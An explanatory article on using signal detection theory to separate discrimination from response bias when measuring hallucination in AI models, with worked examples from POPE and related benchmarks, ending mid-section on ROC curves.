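# Separating discrimination from response bias when measuring hallucination in AI models

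## How discrimination and response bias both enter a hallucination rate

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or contradicts the model's input. Evaluators usually take the cases where a model should have held back and report the fraction in which it asserted something anyway. Two properties of the model affect this hallucination rate. Discrimination is how well the model separates cases where asserting is right from cases where it is wrong. Response bias is how ready the model is to assert anything at all. A model's hallucination rate can therefore fall because the model discriminates better or because it asserts less overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human perception, measures the two properties separately.

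### Why a low rate is ambiguous

Vision-language models take an image and text as input and reply in text. Object hallucination occurs when such a model asserts that the image contains an object that is not in it. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced a set of yes/no object questions called POPE, gives the example of a caption that mentions a meat bowl, a bottle, a beverage and a condiment, none of which are in the picture. Models can also hallucinate objects when asked about them directly. In an example from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), a user asks whether there is a cat in a picture of three birds, and the model answers "Yes".

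The counterpart in text-only models is factual fabrication. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Better perception or better knowledge would reduce both faults, but so would answering "No" or "I don't know" more often. A vision-language model that answers "No" to every question about an object will never hallucinate one, and Kalai and colleagues note that a text model that always outputs "I don't know" commits no errors. Some real models behave this way to a lesser degree. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported in September 2026 that a small model, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted only 29% of the questions on a test of factual recall. It answered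 8% of all the questions correctly, so roughly seven in ten of its attempts failed. Its "non-hallucination rate" was still 78%, because the measure counts each declined question as a success.

Among larger models the pattern is harder to interpret. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the same test, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Argon may be very good at picking out the questions it would get wrong, or it may just decline a lot of questions, and we can't tell which from these two figures.

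Researchers tend to count the objects a model makes up and neglect the ones it leaves out. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) says that omitting an object that is in the picture could also count as hallucination, but that current research gives omissions less emphasis. If omissions aren't counted, a model isn't penalized for saying less.

### Evidence, a threshold and four outcomes

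Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with an example. On a foggy street at night, you hear what might be footsteps and see what might be an outline, and you want to know whether someone is there. The theory assumes that you combine these hints into one number, the strength of the evidence. This number tends to be larger when someone is there, but it varies from night to night and is sometimes higher on an empty street than on an occupied one. A graph of the evidence therefore has two overlapping bell curves, one for empty nights and another, further to the right, for occupied nights.

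Because the curves overlap, you will make some mistakes however careful you are. You can only choose a threshold and say "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. A low threshold catches nearly every walker who is there but also produces many false alarms. Raising it gets rid of the false alarms but makes you miss real people.

Now replace the walker with a cat, and the fog with whatever makes a picture hard for a model to read. A question about an object that is in the image is a signal trial, since "yes" is right. A question about an absent object is a noise trial, since "yes" is wrong. Each trial ends in one of four ways:

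| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal trial (object present) | Hit | Miss |
| Noise trial (object absent) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A false alarm here is an object hallucination. The hit rate, H, is the share of signal trials on which the model says yes, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of noise trials on which it says yes. These two rates are enough to describe the table, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA. For text models, "answering" replaces "saying yes", although deciding what counts as a signal trial takes some work when the model may decline to answer.

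A test needs trials where the correct answer is yes and trials where it is no. In the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) imagines a person who studies 25 faces, is tested on the same 25, and says "yes, I saw that one" every time, scoring 100%. The person may have an excellent memory, or may be an amnesiac who says yes to every face. The test can distinguish these possibilities only if it also includes new faces. Similarly, a model that always says no gets a perfect score on a hallucination test made up entirely of absent objects.

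The idea that errors come from noisy evidence goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated the felt heaviness of a weight as a measurement with random error. His field, psychophysics, which studies how sensations relate to physical stimuli, converged with statistical work on detection in the early 1950s. According to the Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets*, Swets borrowed the idea from the radar experts of the Second World War and adapted it to human decisions. David Green and Swets set out the theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and researchers have since applied it to medical tests, eyewitness identification and baggage screening.

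Signal detection theory separates performance into two measurable parts, discrimination and response bias, and it can be applied to a language model much as it is to a diagnostic test. It does not require the model to perceive anything or to contain an explicit threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the mapping from human observers to language models as "functional, not literal". Whether a given model has internal parts that correspond to discrimination and bias is a separate question, and the measurements do not depend on the answer.

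### The formulas for d' and c

The distance between the two bell curves is the measure of discrimination. Its symbol is d' (pronounced "d-prime"), and many authors call it sensitivity. The position of the threshold is the criterion, c, which measures response bias. In the simplest version of the theory, where both curves have the same spread, an evaluator can recover both from a single pair of rates:

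d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The position is the point that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. The point with 90% of the area to its left is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.90) is 1.28, and by symmetry z(0.10) is −1.28. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion (in Excel the function is NORM.S.INV).

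The unit of d' is therefore one standard deviation of the evidence. A d' of 0 means the curves coincide and the model cannot tell signal from noise. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise the same individual animal in two photographs, converts d' into balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. A d' of 1 corresponds to 69%, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

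That conversion holds only when the threshold sits exactly midway between the curves. Wixted describes two people with equally good memories, both with a d' of about 2, whose accuracy differs by ten percentage points. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 84%. The second says "old" much more freely, to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 74%.

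The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint. A positive c is conservative, meaning the model needs more evidence before it says yes, and a negative c is liberal. Not all authors measure the criterion from the midpoint, so values from different sources may not be comparable. Landy, for example, measures it from the centre of the noise curve. In his worked example, with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials, the criterion is +0.385. The formula above gives a c of −0.20 for the same answers, which is mildly liberal.

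The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual correction is to add half a trial to the count and one to the total, as *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* does for every rate. The correction matters when measuring hallucination because the goal is to have no false alarms. A model with no false alarms in 50 noise trials gets an adjusted FA of about 0.01, and one with none in 500 gets about 0.001. With equal hit rates, the second model's d' is about 0.76 higher only because its test was longer.

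### Three invented models

Suppose three vision-language models, A, B and C, each answer 1,000 questions about objects that are present and 1,000 about objects that are absent.

| Model | H | FA | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |

Two models are tested on the same set of objects, 1,000 of which are present. Model A correctly confirms 700 of the present objects and wrongly confirms 100 absent ones. Model B correctly confirms 900 and wrongly confirms 300. Counting the present objects they miss, each model makes 400 mistakes, so their accuracy is identical, but B hallucinates three times as often. Ranking them by hallucination rate would make A look much better.

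A and B separate present objects from absent ones equally well. A's false-alarm rate of 0.10 puts its threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the noise curve, and its hit rate of 0.70 puts the same threshold 0.52 below the centre of the signal curve. The two curves are therefore 1.81 standard deviations apart (calculated from unrounded values). B's threshold is 0.52 above the noise centre and 1.28 below the signal centre, so its curves are the same distance apart. If B's threshold moved up by 0.76 standard deviations, B would have A's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

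Model C invents as few objects as A and correctly confirms as many as B. Neither A nor B could match both results by changing its threshold, so C discriminates better than either.

Real models can differ in the same way as A and B. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models know when to call an external tool in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, where a hit means calling the tool when the model should. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, were about equally good at telling when to call the tool, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called it, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The remedy is therefore for Gemma to call the tool more often and for Phi to call it less often.

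*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a more extreme threshold in a pilot study of four commercial models, which were asked whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None of the models labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI under any prompt wording. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings placed a random AI-written message above a random human-written one between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, so it had usable evidence but a very high threshold for answering "AI". For GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model, the same figure was 20% to 34%, below the 50% expected by chance. Response bias cannot explain this result, because a shifted threshold applies equally to all messages, whereas below-chance ratings mean that the evidence itself points the wrong way.

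### Along the curve or onto a higher one

The relation between A, B and C is easy to see on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Each model appears as a point, called its operating point. A is at (0.10, 0.70) and B is at (0.30, 0.90). C is at (0.10, 0.90), directly above A and directly to the left of B. A perfect model would be in the top left corner. A model on the diagonal from bottom left to top right has equal hit and false-alarm rates, which means it is guessing.

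If a model's evidence stays fixed while its threshold moves from very strict to very lax, its operating point moves from the bottom left, where the model never answers yes, to the top right, where it always does. This path is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. When d' is above zero, the curve bows upward from the diagonal, and a larger d' bows it further. A and B lie on the same curve, and C lies on a higher one.

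The curve also shows how far the hit rate falls when a model's hallucination rate is very low. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a model on the curve of A and B has a hit rate of about 30%, while a model on C's curve still confirms 59% of the objects that are there. With a laxer threshold, C could reach an FA of 0.30 and an H of 0.98. It would then hallucinate three times as often as A but still be better at discriminating.

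These figures assume bell curves of equal spread, but many models violate this assumption. Testing it requires measuring a whole ROC curve rather than a single operating point. Evaluators often summarise that curve by the area under it (the AUC).

A mitigation is any change in training, decoding or prompting meant to reduce hallucination. It can move the model along its curve, onto a different one, or both. Suppose a developer starts with model B and lowers the false-alarm rate from 0.30 to 0.10. If the hit rate has fallen to 0.70, d' is still 1.81 and the model has only moved along its curve, to the same point as model A. If the hit rate is still 0.90, d' has risen to 2.56 and the model discriminates better. If the hit rate has fallen to 0.50, d' has dropped to 1.28, so the mitigation has damaged discrimination while cutting hallucinations by two thirds. Reporting only the drop from 30%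 to 10% doesn't show which of these happened. A mitigation can also change both discrimination and bias. For example, a hit rate of 0.80 with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 gives a d' of 2.49 and a c of +0.40, so the model would have become both more discriminating and more cautious.

Moving along the curve can still be useful. Model A is the better choice when inventing an object does more harm than overlooking one. But B could have matched A with a stricter threshold, so a developer would be wrong to conclude that the mitigation made the model better at telling which objects are present.

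It is hard to predict from a mitigation's design whether it will change discrimination or response bias. Even retraining can move the criterion without significantly changing discrimination, as Dong and colleagues found with four open models. They first made a copy of each model more likely to act by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, then trained the original to imitate the copy. Accuracy rose for models that had started out conservative and fell for those that had started out permissive.

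Cacioli raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, from 0.1 to 2.0 in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This shifted the criterion, but it also increased how well the models' own probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones, even though temperature looks like a control on the threshold alone. The separation improved without the models learning anything, because the higher setting changed the answers themselves and spread out the probabilities attached to them. The share of correct answers fell, in one model from 59% to 34%.

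## Scoring yes/no questions about objects in images

To compute d' and c for a vision-language model, an evaluator needs images, a reliable list of the objects in each one, and questions about both present and absent objects. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) supplies all three and has become a standard test of object hallucination. Its usual scores mix discrimination with bias, but an evaluator can calculate d' and c from them.

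### How POPE chooses its questions

Earlier tests asked a model to describe a picture and counted the objects it mentioned that were not there. The results depended on the wording of the request. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, invented 10.5% of the objects it mentioned when asked for a short caption and 18.8% when asked for a brief description. POPE instead asks direct questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

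The questions cover 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection whose annotators marked every object from 80 categories. Each photograph gets six questions, three about objects the annotators marked and three about objects they did not. That makes 1,500 signal trials and 1,500 noise trials.

POPE comes in three versions, which differ only in their absent objects:

- The random version draws them at random from the categories missing from the photograph.
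- The popular version takes the three most common categories in the collection that the photograph lacks.
- The adversarial version takes the three missing categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. A kitchen with no refrigerator in view might get a question about a refrigerator.

The last two versions target a known weakness. About half of the objects that four early models invented in their captions came from the ten most common categories. All three versions share the same 1,500 questions about objects that are present, as Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE*, a study of POPE's labels.

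For the two models that the POPE paper checked, answers to direct questions were a good guide to what the model wrote unprompted. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned only 5 of the 1,445 objects it had answered "no" about.

### What accuracy, F1 and the yes-rate leave mixed

Papers that use POPE usually report accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the yes-rate, which is the share of questions the model answers with "yes". Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right. F1, POPE's main score, combines precision and recall, and when half the questions are signal trials it works out as

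F1 = 2H / (1 + H + FA)

A model that always answers "yes" has H = 1 and FA = 1, so its F1 is 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, another early open model, did this on the popular and adversarial versions and scored 66.67%. A model that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero. Neither strategy distinguishes present objects from absent ones, so F1 favours "yes". It also does so when the bias is milder. The invented models A and B have equal accuracy and equal d'. B hallucinates three times as often as A, but its F1 is 81.8% and A's is 77.8%.

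The 66.7% floor also weakens one argument for POPE, that its scores are stable when the questions are reworded. When LLaVA was asked the questions in four different wordings, its F1 stayed between 66.67% and 68.65%. But LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions in the standard wording, and while it kept doing so, its F1 could hardly move far from the floor. The result is therefore little evidence of stability for models that answer "no" more often.

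Accuracy doesn't favour either answer, but it falls whenever the threshold moves away from the midpoint between the two evidence curves. The yes-rate responds to bias but doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a perfect model and a coin flip both have a yes-rate of 50%.

### Recovering H and FA from published scores

Accuracy and the yes-rate are much more useful together. When half the questions are signal trials, the yes-rate Y is the average of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and accuracy A is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate:

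Y = (H + FA) / 2

A = (H + 1 − FA) / 2

Adding the two equations removes FA, and subtracting one from the other removes H:

H = Y + A − 0.5

FA = Y − A + 0.5

If the paper also reports recall, that figure should equal H, so it can be used to check the arithmetic. When a share p of the questions are signal trials, the general formulas are H = (Y + A − 1 + p) / 2p and FA = (Y − A + 1 − p) / 2(1 − p).

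In POPE's original results on the random version, LLaVA's accuracy was 54.4%, barely better than guessing, and MiniGPT-4's was 77.8%. LLaVA answered yes to 95.4% of the questions and MiniGPT-4 to 54.8%. LLaVA therefore had an H of 0.998 and an FA of 0.909, which give a d' of about 1.5 and a c of −2.1. MiniGPT-4 had an H of 0.827 and an FA of 0.270, which give a d' of about 1.6 and a c of −0.2. These results suggest that the two models discriminated about equally well and that the 23-point gap in accuracy came from LLaVA's extreme threshold. LLaVA's d' is uncertain because it rests on only three misses in 1,500 trials, but the model's accuracy badly understates how well it could tell present objects from absent ones.

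Some papers give accuracy and F1 without the yes-rate. In that case, again for a balanced test, H = F1(1 − A) / (1 − F1) and FA = H + 1 − 2A. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) reports these two scores for several newer open models. On the adversarial version they give:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8% | 88.1% | 0.91 | 0.15 | 2.35 | −0.15 |
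| Gemma 3n | 86.8% | 85.6% | 0.79 | 0.05 | 2.43 | +0.42 |

Qwen and Gemma differ in the same way as the hypothetical models A and B. Qwen leads on both published scores, but Gemma discriminates about as well. Gemma hallucinates only a third as often because its threshold for answering "yes" is higher.

A single model's accuracy can also stay nearly the same while its response bias changes. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes training LLaVA-1.5-7B further on wrong answers chosen to be easily confused with the right ones. With the better of two training recipes, accuracy on the popular version changed by only 0.3 points, but the model answered "yes" more often on all three versions. On the adversarial version, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.0% and its yes-rate rose from 43% to 62%. By the formulas above, c went from +0.27 to −0.41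 and d' from 1.88 to 1.60. Most of the shift towards "yes" came from training on the answers alone, and the special loss terms for confusable answers added little.

### Why c moves when the absent objects get harder

Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026), in *RelCheck*, tested the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on 500 questions from each version of POPE before applying a correction method of their own. The uncorrected model shows how c can mislead:

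| Version | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.982 | 0.536 | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| Popular | 0.678 | 0.804 | 0.982 | 0.626 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.622 | 0.860 | 0.982 | 0.738 | 1.5 | −1.4 |

Going down the table, the yes-rate rises and c becomes more negative. Patil and colleagues describe this pattern as a growing bias towards "yes", but nothing suggests that the model lowered its threshold as the questions got harder. Its hit rate is the same in every row, and it answers one question at a time, with no information about which version the question belongs to.

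The evidence from the absent objects changed. A refrigerator is plausible in a kitchen, so asking about a missing one produces more evidence for "yes" than asking about a missing zebra. In the picture of two bell curves, the noise curve moves right, towards the signal curve, while the threshold stays 2.1 standard deviations below the centre of the signal curve. More of the noise curve now lies above the threshold, so false alarms rise.

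The criterion c changes because it is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the signal and noise curves. If the noise curve moves right and the signal curve doesn't move, the midpoint moves right by half as much. Between the random and adversarial versions, d' drops by 0.55 and c by half that, 0.27.

The same thing happens to cautious models. Phi-3.5-Vision, one of nine open models in *To See or To Please* (2026), had a hit rate of 0.76 on all three versions, while its false-alarm rate rose from 0.02 to 0.05 to 0.10. Its c fell from +0.67 to +0.29, which makes the model look less cautious, but it answered "yes" exactly as often when the object was present. To find out whether a threshold has moved, an evaluator should check the hit rate on a fixed set of present objects. Comparisons of c are safest between models, or versions of one model, that answered identical questions.

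### Turning a reply into a yes or a no

Before calculating d' and c, the evaluator has to decide what the model answered, and mistakes at this step can change both values. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary before picking one. Some evaluation code skips the written reply and compares the scores for "yes" and "no".

LLaVA-1.5-7B has four tokens for each word, because it stores "yes", "Yes" and the same two with a space in front as separate entries. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, came across code that compared the lower-case tokens without a space. In 9,000 POPE questions the model never once produced either of them. It always answered with the capitalised tokens that begin with a space. The table shows how much this matters on the adversarial version:

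| Tokens compared | H | FA | F1 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight forms | 0.783 | 0.121 | 82.2% | 1.95 | +0.19 |
| Two forms the model never produces | 0.959 | 0.561 | 76.1% | 1.58 | −0.95 |

The model gave the same answers in both rows. With the wrong tokens, a mildly conservative model appears strongly liberal and worse at discrimination. The six-point difference in F1 is larger than the improvement claimed by five of the six mitigation papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of those papers reports how it read the answers, so it is unclear whether the problem affected any of them.

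An F1 of exactly zero or 66.67% is a warning sign that the scoring code may be misreading the model's answers. When the same authors applied LLaVA-1.5's token numbers to models with other vocabularies, F1 was sometimes exactly zero because the code read every answer as "no". For InstructBLIP, a script that searched the reply for the first "yes" or "no" looked in the wrong place and gave an F1 of 66.67%, as if the model had always said "yes". The remedy is to take the token numbers from each model's own vocabulary and record the first token it produces.

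A reply may also contain neither "yes" nor "no", a problem the POPE paper lists among its limitations. If a script counts such replies as "no", the criterion c rises even though the model never denied that the object was present.

### Rates at or near 0 and 1

When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, the usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which calculates the rate as (x + 0.5) / (n + 1) for x "yes" answers in n trials. A common alternative replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2n) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n), and leaves other rates unchanged.

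Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules by simulating experiments of 20 to 400 trials with a known true d'. The log-linear estimates were usually closer to the true value, and their average never exceeded it. Estimates from the other rule could be too high or too low. Hautus also noted that applying the log-linear rule to every rate, including those that don't need it, treats all data alike.

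Neither rule restores information missing from the test data. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.95 and 100 trials, the average estimate under the alternative rule was only 0.56. The bias shrinks as the number of trials grows, so adding up the counts from all object categories before computing d' is better than averaging a separate d' for each category. POPE has 80 categories and 1,500 signal trials, or about 19 per category, and with so few trials the correction would strongly affect each category's d'.

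A harder problem arises when the hit rate is at its ceiling for every model. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models pairs of words and asked whether the second word had come from the user or from the model itself. In their first experiment the models recognised every one of their own words. After correction the hit rate was about 0.997 for all of them, and z(0.997) is about 2.75, which leaves

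d' = 2.75 − z(FA)

c = −(2.75 + z(FA)) / 2

Only FA varies in these formulas. Substituting one into the other gives c = d'/2 − 2.75, so the two measures carry the same information and cannot separate discrimination from bias. In one condition, Gemma 3 12B wrongly claimed about 52% of the user's words as its own, yet its d' is 2.7. Most of that value reflects the number of trials and the correction. The data show only that the threshold was far below nearly all of the signal trials, and the true d' could be much larger.

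LLaVA v1's table has a milder form of this problem. With about 250 present objects, a hit rate of 0.982 means four or five misses. Three more misses would have lowered d' on the random version from 2.0 to 1.8, the same drop as switching from random to popular objects caused. The three versions can still be compared because they share the same hit rate, but the d' values are imprecise.

Newer models show ceiling effects on questions about both present and absent objects. *To See or To Please* found that seven of its nine models had an accuracy above 85% on POPE, and the F1 scores of the best six were within three points of one another. The study used 200 questions per version, so Phi-3.5-Vision's false-alarm rate of 0.02 on the random version represents two wrong answers. Harder questions help, and they should include present objects that are small or partly hidden and absent objects that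 are plausible in the scene.

### Values of d' below zero

A negative d' means the model answers "yes" more often when the right answer is "no" than when it is "yes". Small negative values can occur by chance if the true d' is zero, but large ones need an explanation.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* reports a test designed to produce negative d' values. In its hardest condition, pairs of different animals were very similar according to an image-similarity model, and pairs showing the same animal were as dissimilar as the photographs allowed. Seventeen of the 18 models had a negative d', from −0.09 down to −0.93. A specialist model trained to re-identify animals scored −0.97 on the zebra pairs. These models were using overall resemblance, a real cue that was misleading in these pairs. When the pairs were random, the average d' was +0.40.

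The models' criterion also grew more negative as the pairs got harder, and according to the paper, they said "yes" more often. As with POPE, the models needn't have lowered their thresholds, because a fixed threshold would give the same result if resemblance rose more in the pairs of different animals than it fell in the pairs of the same animal.

A model can also reverse its answers. In a second experiment, Ranjan and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's d' fell to −0.95 when it received feedback, which they attribute to the model systematically inverting its responses. An evaluator who finds a strongly negative d' should first check for swapped labels or a faulty script. If there are none, the test probably contains a misleading cue, and it would be wrong to report that the model showed no discrimination.

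### Wrong labels

All these measures depend on the labels being right. For *RePOPE*, two people re-examined every POPE question and marked each object as present, absent or ambiguous.

| Questions | Wrong label | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects (shared by all versions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent, random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Absent, popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Absent, adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

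Most errors among the "present" labels come from mistaking one object for a similar one, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. When annotators wrongly labelled an object "absent", they had typically overlooked something small or half hidden, like a person in the background. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, for example whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

In POPE, 9.3% of the objects labeled "present" are absent, so a model that never hallucinated could have a hit rate of at most 90.7%. InternVL2.5-26B's hit rate was 93.5%, which means at least 40 of its hits must have been hallucinations that were counted as correct answers.

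Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models again. The order by F1 changed a great deal. On the random version InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to fourth, while Ovis2-4B rose from eighth to first. Their published counts allow a closer look:

| Model | Labels | H | FA | F1 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | Original | 0.935 | 0.040 | 94.7% | 3.3 | +0.12 |
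| InternVL2.5-26B | Corrected | 0.992 | 0.069 | 95.0% | 3.9 | −0.47 |
| Ovis2-4B | Original | 0.863 | 0.016 | 91.8% | 3.2 | +0.53 |
| Ovis2-4B | Corrected | 0.960 | 0.030 | 95.9% | 3.6 | +0.06 |

On the original labels, the two models discriminated about equally well, and InternVL led on F1 because it had a lower threshold for answering "yes". The corrected labels removed most of both models' misses. InternVL's fell from 98 to 9, since nearly all of them had been on questions with wrong or doubtful labels. The models then differed mainly in false alarms, and Ovis had fewer. InternVL's d' is still at least as high as Ovis's, although it now depends on only nine misses. The new ranking therefore reflects the models' thresholds and doesn't show that Ovis discriminates better.

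The corrections also changed InternVL's c from slightly conservative to clearly liberal. On the random version, the number of false alarms almost doubled for most models, because the original labels had produced few of them and the corrections added about 140 objects wrongly labelled "present" to the noise trials. On the adversarial version, false alarms fell slightly because some of the objects labelled "absent" were actually in the images.

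With the corrected labels, the test is no longer balanced. The random version has 1,159 present objects and 1,615 absent ones, so calculating H and FA from accuracy and the yes-rate requires the general formulas, with p = 0.42.

### Confidence intervals when questions share an image

Since d' is estimated from a limited number of trials, it needs a confidence interval. If the trials were independent, the standard error of z(H) would be roughly √(H(1 − H)/n) divided by the height of the standard normal curve at z(H), and the same formula would apply to FA. The standard error of d' is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two standard errors. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial version, with all eight tokens, this gives a d' of 1.95 ± 0.11. With 200 questions instead of 3,000, the margin would be ± 0.42.

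POPE's trials are not independent, however. Its 3,000 questions concern only 500 photographs, and a dark or cluttered photograph may cause errors on several questions at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that ignoring such groups gives the wrong standard error, and that the correct one depends on how closely the answers within a group are related. The standard error stays the same if they are unrelated, but each group counts as a single observation if they always agree. Each POPE photograph has three questions about absent objects, so in the worst case the 1,500 noise trials carry as much information as 500 independent ones, and the confidence interval is √3, or about 1.7, times as wide.

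An evaluator can avoid guessing where on this scale a model lies by using a cluster bootstrap. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) applies one to questions that share a chart, and the same steps work for POPE:

1. Draw 500 photographs at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all six questions for each photograph drawn, count the hits and false alarms, apply the log-linear correction and compute d' and c.
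3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

To compare two models, or one model before and after a mitigation, the evaluator should use the same photographs for both in each draw and record the difference in d'. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about aerial video, recomputes its derived scores within each draw in this way. Subtracting the ends of two separate intervals would ignore that many of the same photographs are hard for both models.

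The results for the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B show why intervals matter. That study used 444 questions per version, so each d' has a margin of about ±0.28 even if the questions are independent. The drop in d' from 1.88 to 1.60 is no larger than this margin and could be noise. The margin on c is half as wide, because c is half the sum of the two z values, so the shift from +0.27 to −0.41 is far too large to attribute to chance.

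### What matched pairs add

POPE asks about different objects in its signal and noise trials, and a model can exploit the difference without looking at the image. In the random version, the present objects tend to belong to common categories, while the absent ones come from all 80 categories. A model that always said "yes" to people and chairs and "no" to zebras would probably have a d' above zero. The popular version removes this advantage by asking about common objects that are missing from the image.

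Matched pairs deal with the problem more directly. The evaluator asks the same question about two versions of an image, and "yes" is the right answer for only one of them. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so each pair produces either a hit and a false alarm or a miss and a correct rejection. Over many pairs, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are equal, so its d' is zero.

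For *HALLUSIONBENCH*, an early test of this kind, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) edited images by hand so that the correct answers changed. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V, then the strongest model, got credit for 31% of the questions, and the other models tested got credit for less than 16%. They measured bias separately by taking the percentage of questions the model answered "yes" and subtracting the percentage whose correct answer was "yes". This yes-percentage difference is zero whenever misses and false alarms are equally numerous, whether the model is excellent or guessing. It also has the same weakness as c when questions get harder. For LLaVA v1, it would be +26, +30 and +36 points on the three versions of POPE, although the model's hit rate never changed.

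Pairs also show what kind of error a model makes. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (2026) pairs original images with altered ones and records how often a model gives the same answer to both. The correct answer always differs between the two images, so identical answers mean that the model missed the change. Other tests keep the image and change the question. MME, an older benchmark, asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Patil and colleagues report that LLaVA v1 did not get both right for any of the 30 images that tested object positions.

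The share of pairs answered correctly depends on the model's threshold for saying "yes" as well as on its discrimination, even though a model that always says "yes" scores zero. Suppose a model has a d' of 1.81 and its answers to the two halves of a pair are independent. With the threshold at the midpoint, it gets 67% of the pairs right. With a threshold low enough to give a hit rate of 0.99, it gets only 30% right, although its d' is still 1.81.

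A related measure is how often a model that correctly accepts the true statement in a pair also accepts the false one. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) uses it to test vision-language models in Arabic and English. For AIN, an Arabic model, the rate in Modern Standard Arabic fell from 0.55 to 0.35 when the prompt asked for an answer followed by a reason. The authors suggest that having to justify an answer makes the model rely more on the image. The rate would also fall if the model became more reluctant to say "yes", so testing their explanation also requires the hit rate on the true statements.

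## Drawing an ROC curve from a model's answers

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence has the same spread on signal and noise trials. If it doesn't, d' changes whenever the threshold moves, and a model that has only become more cautious can appear to discriminate better. Measuring the whole ROC curve avoids this error but requires graded evidence for each question rather than just a "yes" or "no".

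### How d' changes when only the threshold moves

A dog may fill a photograph or be a few brown pixels behind a fence. The evidence for "yes" may therefore vary more among present objects than among absent ones. Suppose an invented model, D, has noise evidence with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and signal evidence with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67. Different thresholds give these results:

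| Threshold | FA | H | H − FA | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 2.02 |
| 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.86 |
| 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 1.41 |
| 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.20 |

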